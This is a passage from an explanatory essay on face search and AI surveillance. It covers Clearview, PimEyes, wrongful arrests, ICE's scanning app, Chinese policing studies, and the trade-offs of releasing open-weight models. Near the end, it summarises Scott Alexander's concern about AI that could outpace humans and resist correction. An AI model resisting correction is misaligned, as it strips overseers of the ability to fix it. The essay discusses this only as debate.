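Google's decision probably delayed a public face search by two to five years. The five-year estimate runs from Schmidt's remarks in 2011 to FindFace's launch in 2016, and assumes that Google would otherwise have launched a product at once. The technology was still poor in 2011, so the two-year estimate starts in 2014, when Facebook's researchers published a program that came close to human performance on a standard test.

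Face recognition software was still weak in 2014. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, while programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. A service launched in 2011 would often have failed on ordinary snapshots, so some of the delay would have happened anyway.

Nobody outside Google knows how good its program was. A Google launch might have caused enough alarm to bring in strict laws before Clearview existed, in which case Google's restraint did harm. Or it might have made face search so ordinary that no legislature dared to remove it. The extra years would have been most valuable if governments had used them to write rules. Illinois had passed a biometric privacy law in 2008, but Congress passed no general law on face recognition.

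The companies that held back face search have had a more lasting effect on how many people use it. No company has put a search for strangers into the standard camera app of a billion phones. Someone who wants to identify a woman on a train has to know that PimEyes exists and usually has to pay. These obstacles deter people who are merely curious much more than they deter a stalker or a police force.

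### Suspects and victims found

Police have used face search to solve crimes they might not have solved otherwise. In 2019 the Indiana State Police had a bystander's video of a shooting in a park, but the gunman was not in the government databases they could search. Clearview found him within 20 minutes, in a video posted on social media with his name in the caption. The New York police reported 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests in 2019, including some in 68 murder cases and 66 rape cases. They did not say how many led to convictions, or how many suspects detectives would have found by other means.

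The strongest case for face search is probably identifying victims of child abuse, because a victim in a video usually can't come forward and may never have been in a police database. A retired Indiana police chief told *The New York Times* in 2020 that detectives had used Clearview to search for 21 victims of one offender and had identified 14. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security spent three weeks using face recognition and other tools on old cases, and reported 311 probable identifications of unknown victims.

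Members of the public have had successes too. Daniela Klette, a suspected member of Germany's Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for more than 30 years when a journalist searched for her with PimEyes. In about half an hour he found recent pictures of a woman at a Berlin dance club. The police arrested Klette in February 2024, although they said a tip from the public had led them to her. PimEyes can also help people find intimate pictures of themselves that somebody posted without their consent.

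### Wrongful arrests and stalking

Robert Williams was one of the first Americans known to have been wrongly arrested because of a face search. In January 2020 Detroit police held him for about 30 hours over stolen watches. The software had compared a blurry still from a shop's camera with a state database, and his old driving licence picture was ninth on its list of candidates. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him from a set of photographs. The software had listed lookalikes, as investigative searches do, and the police had treated one of them as the thief.

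Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone or hold a photo line-up based on a face search alone. The line-up rule matters because a lookalike chosen by software will also look like the culprit to a witness.

*The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025, and more have come to light since. New York police held Trevis Williams for two days in 2025 over an indecent exposure case, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. That same year, Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, until bank records showed she had been at home.

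These cases are few compared with the nearly one million searches that American police had made with Clearview by 2023, according to its chief executive. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably much higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used face recognition. Private guards make mistakes as well. NIST cites a finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that software at Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, produced thousands of false matches. The commission banned the company from using face recognition for five years.

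Accurate face search helps stalkers. Within weeks of FindFace's launch in 2016, users of a Russian web forum were using it to identify women who had appeared in pornography and sending the pictures to the women's families. Before Clearview became publicly known, it let investors and their friends try its app, and the billionaire John Catsimatidis used it to identify a man his daughter was having dinner with. Nobody has a count of such uses, and a woman who gets a message from a stranger can't easily tell that he found her name from her face.

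Lawsuits have limited who may use Clearview. In 2022 it settled with the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed not to sell its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* notes that the settlement also barred state and local police in Illinois from using the database, but not federal agencies. In a separate case, a judge approved a settlement in 2025 that gave people whose photos had been scraped a 23 per cent stake in the company, so they will earn more if Clearview's business grows.

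### Immigration agents with phones

An app called Mobile Fortify has changed American street policing. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) point a phone at someone, and the app searches government records for a name and immigration status. Its databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Illinois and Chicago, which sued the government in January 2026, said agents had used it more than 100,000 times. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) describes agents scanning teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois.

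NIST's rule of thumb shows why a large database is a problem. If the chance of a false match were one in a billion, a search of 1.2 billion pictures of different people would still return about one wrong person on average. At one in a million, the rate Apple claims for unlocking an iPhone, it would return 1,200. The real figure should be lower, since many of the images show the same people. The Department of Homeland Security has also said the app uses a high threshold and searches only limited immigration records. But agents take the pictures outdoors, sometimes while the person is turning away.

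Agents may also trust the app too much. Common Dreams quotes Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, who said ICE officials had told lawmakers that a match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said an officer could then ignore a birth certificate showing the person was American. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, which quotes an article in *Wired*, explains that the app does not verify identity. In an Oregon case, an agent testified that colleagues had scanned the same woman twice and received two different names, neither of which was hers.

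Courts have so far done more to restrain immigration arrests than face scanning. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that face recognition and a map-based app helped drive the arrests in the Oregon case, and that the judge issued a preliminary injunction restricting arrests without a warrant. In Maine, people who had filmed immigration agents sued over the collection of their faces and personal data. On March 23, 2026, a judge said the case raised "serious constitutional issues" but refused an emergency order because the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win (Mealey's *TRO Denied In Putative Class Suit Over Government’s Biometric Data Collection* (2026)).

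A scan can affect someone long after the agent has left. According to an internal document that 404 Media published in 2025, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the pictures, including those of citizens, for 15 years. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) uses records from the Maine case to show how information that ICE holds about a person can reach the officers who screen travellers at the border. Somebody who filmed an arrest might therefore face extra questions when returning from a holiday. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* describes the complaint that people may not know agents have scanned them and have no clear way to challenge a match.

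The tool is also spreading to local forces. CBP released a version for state and local police in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Some local officers had access to an ICE app by June 2026, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to extend access to potentially more than 1,000 agencies. Sheriffs could then use the federal government's face recognition even if they had never bought their own or their voters would have objected to the purchase.

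Google's restraint made little difference here. The government already had photographs from visas, passports and border crossings, and its own list of AI systems names NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify. It lacked pictures from the web, but ICE got access to those through a contract it signed with Clearview in September 2025.

### Adding faces to Flock's footage

Like Google, Flock has ruled out facial recognition, in this case for its number plate readers. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has said, "We will not add facial recognition to our devices." *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition to Flock* (Koebler, 2026) reported on September 29 that another company, VIDIZMO, was offering to add it instead.

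In May 2026 a VIDIZMO salesperson emailed the deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee. The salesperson promised to combine Flock's data with video from officers' body cameras, so that investigators could search all of it "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". The department told Koebler that it did not take a call with the company.

The product was less advanced than the email implied. VIDIZMO's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, admitted that the company had not built the tool to export Flock's data and had never run face recognition on footage from Flock's cameras. But it already sells face recognition for other video, and Khan said he "would love to do the integration". He thought Flock should offer the feature itself, with privacy protections, instead of avoiding the question.

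Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Finds a Way*, argues that such companies can't regulate themselves, because "one company's red line is another company's business opportunity". Google's experience supports this, but the Flock case does not yet, because there is no known customer or working product. Khan's plan would not need Flock's cooperation, since police can export clips they have a right to see, and Khan said Flock had not been told of the idea. Flock could forbid this use in its contracts, but it would struggle to detect a breach once a clip was on a police computer.

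The results might also be poor. Flock designed its plate readers to photograph vehicles, so a driver's face will often be small, in shadow or out of view, and Grother's tests suggest that such pictures produce false matches. Flock's live video cameras, which VIDIZMO also names in its marketing, would probably provide clearer pictures of faces.

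## AI cameras in Chinese policing

VIDIZMO's salesperson offered an American police force a single search across footage from different companies' cameras. Chinese police have been working towards a similar nationwide system since around 2000. They also had more records to connect, because China kept extensive records on its residents long before its cameras could identify people.

### What the police had before AI

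Chinese police issue identity cards and run the household register, which records where each person officially lives. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports that people need a national ID to buy anything from a SIM card to a ticket for stand-up comedy, so a phone or purchase can usually be traced to a name. Schwarck (2017), in *Behind the Golden Shield*, describes a police network meant to link surveillance equipment across the country with these digital records.

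People also did much of the monitoring. From the mid-2000s, cities divided neighbourhoods into small grids and assigned each one a worker who knew the residents and reported problems. The U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *China’s Policing At Home and Abroad* (2026) says that recent reforms have strengthened local policing alongside digital surveillance.

The Communist Party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. If software wrongly picks out a suspect, that person therefore has little chance of correcting the mistake at trial.

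### What AI added

China has more than 600 million street cameras, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, though that probably includes many private ones. At the Flash-Lite price used earlier, describing the video from all of them around the clock would cost about $600 billion a year, nearly three times the roughly $210 billion China spends on public security. Most of the analysis therefore has to come from cheaper software that looks for something specific, such as a face, a number plate or a crowd.

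Procurement documents show what officials want from AI cameras. The Pudong district of Shanghai runs a "City Brain", a control centre that had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021 and tracks everything from emergency calls to rubbish violations. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in the district, asked for software that would detect illegal parking and unauthorised street stalls, and enforce the rules automatically. The software also had to raise an alarm when crowds gathered, but the document did not specify what kind. Baidu, best known for its search engine, won the contract. The tender describes only what officials wanted, and Ryan and colleagues could not establish how the automatic enforcement works in practice.

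In 2020 a police newspaper reported that the equivalent system in Hangzhou matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain in February 2025, weeks after the model's release. That same month, police in Weiyuan, a county in the poor province of Gansu, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that would warn police as an incident began and learn from footage of any incident it missed.

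Some of the new software monitors officials. In Shanghai, a language model reviews evidence and recommends whether to prosecute. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against its advice has to explain why and submit a form for approval. The East German guards could decline to shoot without seeking approval first. A regime may still need people to carry out its orders, but software like this makes it harder for them to disobey quietly.

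### Xinjiang

The most severe use of these systems has been against Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, in north-western China. A police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined information from cameras, checkpoints, phone scanners and officers' visits to homes. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used with the database and found that it flagged people for investigation for lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door.

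According to leaked documents that a consortium of journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and criminally detained another 706, so two-thirds of those flagged lost their freedom. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the platform misidentified some people or wrongly classed them as high-risk, but that police had orders to follow it without question.

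More accurate cameras would have prevented some of the mistaken identities, but people correctly identified as having done something lawful would still have been detained. Xinjiang also expanded its security force rather than relying on software alone to make up for a shortage of officers. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017. The platform supplied names for this much larger force to act on.

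### The case for the system

Chinese officials say AI makes people safer. Ji Jing's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. The article doesn't compare places that use more AI with places that use less. Murders in large American cities fell by about a fifth in the same year without any comparable system, so a national decline is weak evidence that the cameras reduce crime.

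Narrower uses are easier to defend. In 2021 Chinese police reported finding more than 10,000 people who had gone missing or been abducted as children, some of them decades earlier, with the help of DNA tests and face matching. Hong Kong's police turned on face recognition across their SmartView camera network on November 16, 2026, and say it could find children lost in crowds. They promise that officers will review whatever the system flags and that the force will keep personal data for no more than six months (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). The police also say the network protects national security, and Hong Kong has used its national security law to jail opposition politicians.

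Surveys suggest that many Chinese people accept the technology. In 2021 Genia Kostka and colleagues published a survey of about 6,600 internet users in four countries. About 67 per cent of the Chinese respondents accepted face recognition, compared with 50 per cent in Britain, 48 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Germany. Some of this support is surely real, since people everywhere want convenience and less crime.

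It is hard to measure how much Chinese people support surveillance, because they may not tell a stranger what they think of their government. Researchers can protect them with a list experiment, in which each person reads several statements and says only how many they agree with, not which ones. A random half get one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who agree with it. Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues reported in 2024 that more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. That study was about the party, not cameras, but fear of answering honestly could also inflate reported support for surveillance.

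Support also depends on what people know. The Chinese government's social credit system rates people and companies for trustworthiness, and in another experiment, Chinese students supported it less after learning that officials could use it for repression.

### Sales claims and failures

In 2018 a camera system in Ningbo that showed jaywalkers' faces on a public screen to shame them identified Dong Mingzhu, the head of a large air conditioner company, as a jaywalker. It had detected her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. The same year, *The New York Times* found that a similar screen in Xiangyang displayed offenders five or six days late because workers had to match the pictures by hand. Face recognition has improved greatly since then, but Chinese vendors now make claims that are harder to test.

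*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 advertised cameras that measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Software can estimate a pulse from slight changes in skin colour, but a fast pulse doesn't show why someone is nervous. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists found that facial movements are an unreliable guide even to emotions. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a robot dog, shown at another fair, that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. A demonstration like this doesn't show how the robot would respond in harder cases, such as a cook carrying a knife between two kitchens.

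Bureaucracy is also a problem. In the RAND report *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry it out. They call AI "a workaround, not a restructuring", and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities. The Tehran cameras are one example, since a hacker who breaks into a system that combines information for the police can get all of it.

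### Does unrest lead police to buy AI?

None of this shows whether the technology prevents protest. Simply comparing protest in places with more and less equipment would mislead, because police buy more where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese prefectures (usually a city and its surroundings), addressed part of this problem.

The study took its data on unrest from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. GDELT contained 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020. The data on purchases came from a search of nearly three million government contracts, which found 28,023 between public security agencies and face recognition firms. One of these, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

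The study's data on unrest are weaker than its other data. Going by its averages, only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. Censorship may also have kept some events out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally allowed news of local unrest, and that their own results were similar when they analysed protests, demands and threats separately.

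They first compared each prefecture with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), police purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.7 contracts. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it.

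But something else, such as a local economic crisis, could have caused both the unrest and the spending. The team therefore used the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep people at home but gives the police no obvious reason to buy face recognition. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped to bring about, the unrest is probably the cause. A statistical program picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When the team used only the unrest that these predicted, the effect was larger, at about 1.2 to 1.3 additional contracts.

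This method fails if the weather affects purchases other than through unrest, for example by damaging the local economy and the government's income. Adjusting for both did not change the result. A more serious weakness is that weather alone did not predict unrest well, so the method also needed the information about unrest elsewhere. Nationwide discontent might frighten some police forces into buying equipment even if there was no unrest in their own area.

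Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the argument that perception software saves labour, and it is based on actual hiring rather than estimates of what surveillance would cost.

### Do the purchases reduce later unrest?

The team used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Weather that normally encourages unrest had less effect where police had already bought a lot of face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the effect by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many cameras, but cameras by themselves made no difference.

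The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from almost no reduction to about half. Although the weather was random, the police had chosen where to buy AI, so Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and banks, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result does not simply reflect modern, well-run local government. Past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders did not explain it either. However, a police force that bought face recognition may also have recruited informers or jailed organisers, which would not appear in the contracts.

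It is unclear from the study whether the cameras deterred people or helped the police find them. The researchers do not believe that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, after the period they studied, crowds in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Afterwards the police traced even some protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them at home not to protest again. The technology probably made people more afraid to join another protest.

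### What the contracts did for the firms

Police contracts also seem to have helped the companies build products for other customers. The team counted each firm's registered software before and after its first police contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest. Within two years, the firm had produced about ten more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers such as shops. These firms had not been growing faster than others before their contracts. A likely reason is that a contract brings money and access to police data, and a firm can reuse what it learns from the data.

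Winning any government contract might have produced the effect, so the team also looked at firms whose first contract was with another public body in a place with as much unrest. The police contractors still produced 9.8 more products than these firms. When the team adjusted for the size of the firm and the contract, the gap shrank to 4.0 and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap remained statistically significant when the team measured unrest as the amount predicted from the weather. Beraja and colleagues consider the adjustment too strict because money is one of the ways a contract helps.

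A count of products is also a weak measure of their quality, and the program that sorted them by type of customer was right only 72 per cent of the time. The team found no sign that the contracts held back other face recognition firms, but could not tell whether the contracts drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

### Did public release matter?

The usual worry is that a government will adopt a tool made for the public, but in China products for the public also grew out of tools made for the police. Public release still supplied some of the ingredients:

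| Ingredient | Main source | Role of public release |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Published research from around the world | Large |
| Training data | Police photographs and video, plus some public collections | Small |
| Language models | DeepSeek and other Chinese models | Moderate, because open weights made them cheap to adopt |
| Chips | American makers, and increasingly Huawei | None, since these were sales |
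| Finished systems | Chinese firms such as Baidu and the speech company iFlytek | None, since the firms sold directly to the state |

Research mattered most to the development of AI cameras for Chinese policing. In 2015 Microsoft researchers in Beijing published ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper vision networks, and developers around the world adopted it. Jian Sun, one of its authors, soon became chief scientist at Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company. In 2016 Microsoft also published about ten million photos of 100,000 people's faces. It withdrew the collection in 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese surveillance suppliers had used it, but other people already had copies. China's security forces also do their own AI research, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that computer vision was their most active field.

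Withholding this research might have delayed the police, but it would also have delayed medical imaging and driverless cars. Withholding a consumer product would have done much less to delay the police, because they had domestic suppliers and far more pictures of Chinese faces than any foreign company.

Open language models probably help the poorest police forces most. Shanghai could have paid for a custom model, but a rural county like Weiyuan might have had none. Even so, the state is funding its own models to monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly. Meta's open speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages might save the state some of that work.

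Foreign companies also contributed through sales. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor to design the Golden Shield. The Insider reports that Chinese firms still want American chips because domestic factories can't make enough. Governments can restrict such exports, but the same chips can train models for both police and hospitals.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

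*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country, and that its lead is larger than in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China. They are especially likely to import it after unrest at home, just as Chinese police forces are especially likely to buy it after unrest.

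Strong democracies also sell face recognition technology. In 2023, *Wired* reported on an early version of the study and put the number of face recognition export deals at 201 for Chinese companies and 128 for American ones. But in that version, Beraja and colleagues found no comparable tilt towards autocracies in AI imports from the United States, or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. This makes it less likely that autocracies just buy more of everything from China. A Harvard summary of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* adds that the pattern is strongest among countries that lack AI investment of their own. Buying from China saves these countries years of development.

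The imports coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this doesn't show that the cameras caused it, because a government that has decided to suppress its opponents will probably weaken the courts and buy cameras in the same year.

Buyers of the software also don't get China's registers, neighbourhood workers or party discipline. Russia makes excellent face recognition software itself, yet in May 2026 only about 7 per cent of its 15 million cameras were connected to AI, according to The Insider. A government can now get the software fairly easily, but if it wants China's results it has to spend years building the rest.

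## Rules on release and rules on use

If most governments can already get perception software, blocking one more release may achieve little. The effect depends on what each government could do without that release. Lawmakers can instead restrict how people and states use the tools, but such rules help only if somebody enforces them.

### What one release adds

A simple formula captures the idea of marginal risk:

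Net value = benefit − (added probability of misuse × harm)

The added probability is the chance of misuse after the release minus the chance without it. Suppose a new home-camera model would bring a country benefits worth 100 units, and a government that used it to hunt down its critics would do 2,000 units of harm. These numbers and the percentages below are invented:

| | The state would have a similar tool anyway | The state would not |
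|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse without the release | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of misuse with the release | 31% | 12% |
| Added probability | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
| Added harm | 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 | 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 |
| Net value | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 200 = −100 |

With these values, a release is worthwhile if it adds less than five percentage points. The release passes this test in the first country, even though people there are in much more danger, because their government hardly needs it. But open weights would reach both countries at once. If each gained the full benefit, the total would be 80 − 100, or −20, so a developer who looked only at the first country would wrongly conclude that the release was worthwhile.

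The formula can also mislead developers who apply it separately. Suppose three companies have built equivalent tools, and a release by any one of them would raise the chance of misuse in the second country from 2 to 12 per cent. Each expects the others to release, so it counts its own contribution as zero and releases too. Together they have added ten percentage points. Successive releases can also add up to a substantial risk even if each one looks acceptable, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A reviewer who ignores any increase of one percentage point could approve ten releases that together add ten points.

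Nobody has real numbers to put into the formula for state surveillance. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a six-step test that would at least show where an assessment relies on guesses. An assessor names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk, lists the existing defences, gives evidence of how much risk open models add, considers how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked left the analysis incomplete.

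Kapoor and colleagues tried their test on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. They judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but that finding is now outdated because models have become much better at finding flaws. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, since open models made the images far easier to produce and users could remove any safeguards. None of the seven studies concerned state surveillance. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or address unforeseen dangers.

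### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

A release can reduce harm if it helps people protect themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from published research.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, whether they can understand it, and how much money and skill they need to turn it into an attack. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code or trained weights extends the zone to people with less skill or money. With open weights, Weiyuan's police are probably inside the zone, while Shanghai's are above it.

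Defenders may also have known about the problem already. If they didn't, the benefit of telling them depends on how many people will then work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Security researchers therefore usually publish flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. AI researchers borrowed this custom. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, and called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers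 often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software flaws is a poor guide to AI, because AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals who cloned a chief executive's voice relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody wants to give up. Some physical weaknesses are just as hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Face search is more like the lock problem than a software flaw. People can't replace their faces, and publishing a face-matching method doesn't help a passer-by avoid a match or even learn that a search took place.

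They tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases. This conclusion covers only security and leaves out benefits such as captions for deaf people. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish the same thing soon, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That avoids the mistake of the three companies in the example, but only if the others also hold back. Google, for example, held back a tool for searching strangers' faces, but other companies sold one.

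### From vision research to surveillance patents

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, tried to measure how much computer vision research ends up in surveillance. They collected papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and every patent they could find that cited one, for a total of more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025, according to Nature Asia (2025).

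Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line. They found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. Most dealt specifically with bodies or body parts (71 per cent of papers and 65 per cent of patents). Only one paper and one patent were solely about things other than people.

From this reading, the team made a list of words that suggested a technology was aimed at people, the places they live in or other personal data. They checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often meant computer memory. A program then counted any patent containing at least one of the remaining words as a surveillance patent. Among papers that patents had cited, 50 per cent of those from the 1990s had led to a surveillance patent, compared with 79 per cent of those from the 2010s.

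The number of such papers rose from about 330 to about 1,840, more than fivefold. Much of that increase came from growth in patenting generally. If the share had stayed at 50 per cent, the number would still have risen 3.5-fold.

A word on a list is also weak evidence of surveillance. The study defines surveillance as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people, a definition broad enough to include a car that brakes for pedestrians. A patent's citation of a paper doesn't show that the inventor needed the paper, that anyone built the invention, or that a police force bought it. CSET took a narrower approach, studying only research that could be used to monitor people, such as face recognition. It cautioned that any one use may involve only a small part of computer vision, and that companies often use even these methods harmlessly, such as to tag friends in photographs.

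The figures show that observing people is central to the field rather than the work of a few rogue laboratories. They aren't enough to calculate the added probability in the formula, because that requires knowing what police would have done without the papers.

Refusing to grant surveillance patents would probably not help. In *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, Wernick (2023) argues that patent examiners are badly placed to judge how a government will use an invention. Published patents also let outsiders see what an otherwise secretive industry is developing.

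### Who keeps control after release

The form of release affects who can intervene later:

| Form | Who can refuse a user | Who can inspect the tool | Can the developer reverse it? | Where the pictures and sound go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nobody, once copies circulate | Anyone with the skill and hardware | No | A computer the user owns or rents |
| Hosted access | The provider | The provider; outsiders can only send it test material | Yes | The provider's computers |
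| Finished device | The seller, and later the maker if the device relies on its servers | The maker, and researchers who take it apart | Partly, through updates or a recall | The device, the maker's servers or both |
| Withholding | The developer | The developer | There is nothing to reverse | Nowhere outside the developer |

Kapoor and colleagues point out, however, that many users run open-weight models through hosting companies, which know what they are running and could turn some customers away. This might stop a small stalking business, but not a state that can run the model in its own data centre.

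Models with open weights are much easier to inspect than hosted ones. Researchers can study their internals and repeat one another's tests. Providers of hosted models regularly retire old versions, and research based on those versions can then no longer be checked. Such checks matter for a tool that makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

A provider that hosts the model can refuse to serve a police force, but it also gathers customers' video in one place, where a court order or a hacker can reach it. If the weights are open, a family can run the model at home and keep its video there, but a police force can also use its own copy as it likes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. For surveillance, the answer depends partly on whether people have more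 to fear from the state using the model or from the state getting their data.

### Would open tools protect the public?

If only governments and a few companies have good perception software, they can watch everybody else without being watched in return. Supporters of openness want to prevent that. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that the concentration of power in a few technology companies was perhaps the biggest danger of AI, and that open models counter it by letting others compete and do research.

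Citizens have already used face recognition on the police. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that identifies Los Angeles police officers by comparing a photograph with official portraits obtained through public records requests. Somebody hit by an officer with a covered badge could use it to find the officer's name for a complaint. But Dwarkesh's point about leverage applies here, because the person must still ask a police department or a court to act, while an officer who identifies a protester can arrest her.

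Scott Alexander made an early case against openness on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman had just announced OpenAI and promised to share its work. Altman expected that if many people had AIs, they would be able to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander's post, *Should AI Be Open?*, answered with a story about two developers. Dr Good wants to test his AI for years before he turns it on, and Dr Amoral wants to finish first. If Dr Good publishes his designs, Dr Amoral can download them and start at once, so the most careless developer determines how soon the AI is turned on.

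Alexander worried about AI that might quickly become more intelligent than people and resist correction. A camera model has no goals, so Dr Amoral would gain little by skipping the tests. Alexander grants that if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, openness has a benefit, because it prevents anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. His argument is therefore closer to a case for releasing narrow AI than a case against it.

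His reply to fears of monopoly is less convincing here, because he expected governments to break up or regulate any company that became too powerful, and in the surveillance case the government may itself be the monopolist. The same problem affects Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy. They admit that open image and voice generators have already proved riskier than closed ones, but they would rather punish misuse, for example by acting against websites that distribute fake intimate pictures, than restrict the models. That makes sense when the state wants to stop the misuse, but if the state is responsible for it, the remedy depends on judges and legislators who are willing to act against their own police.

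### Release in stages

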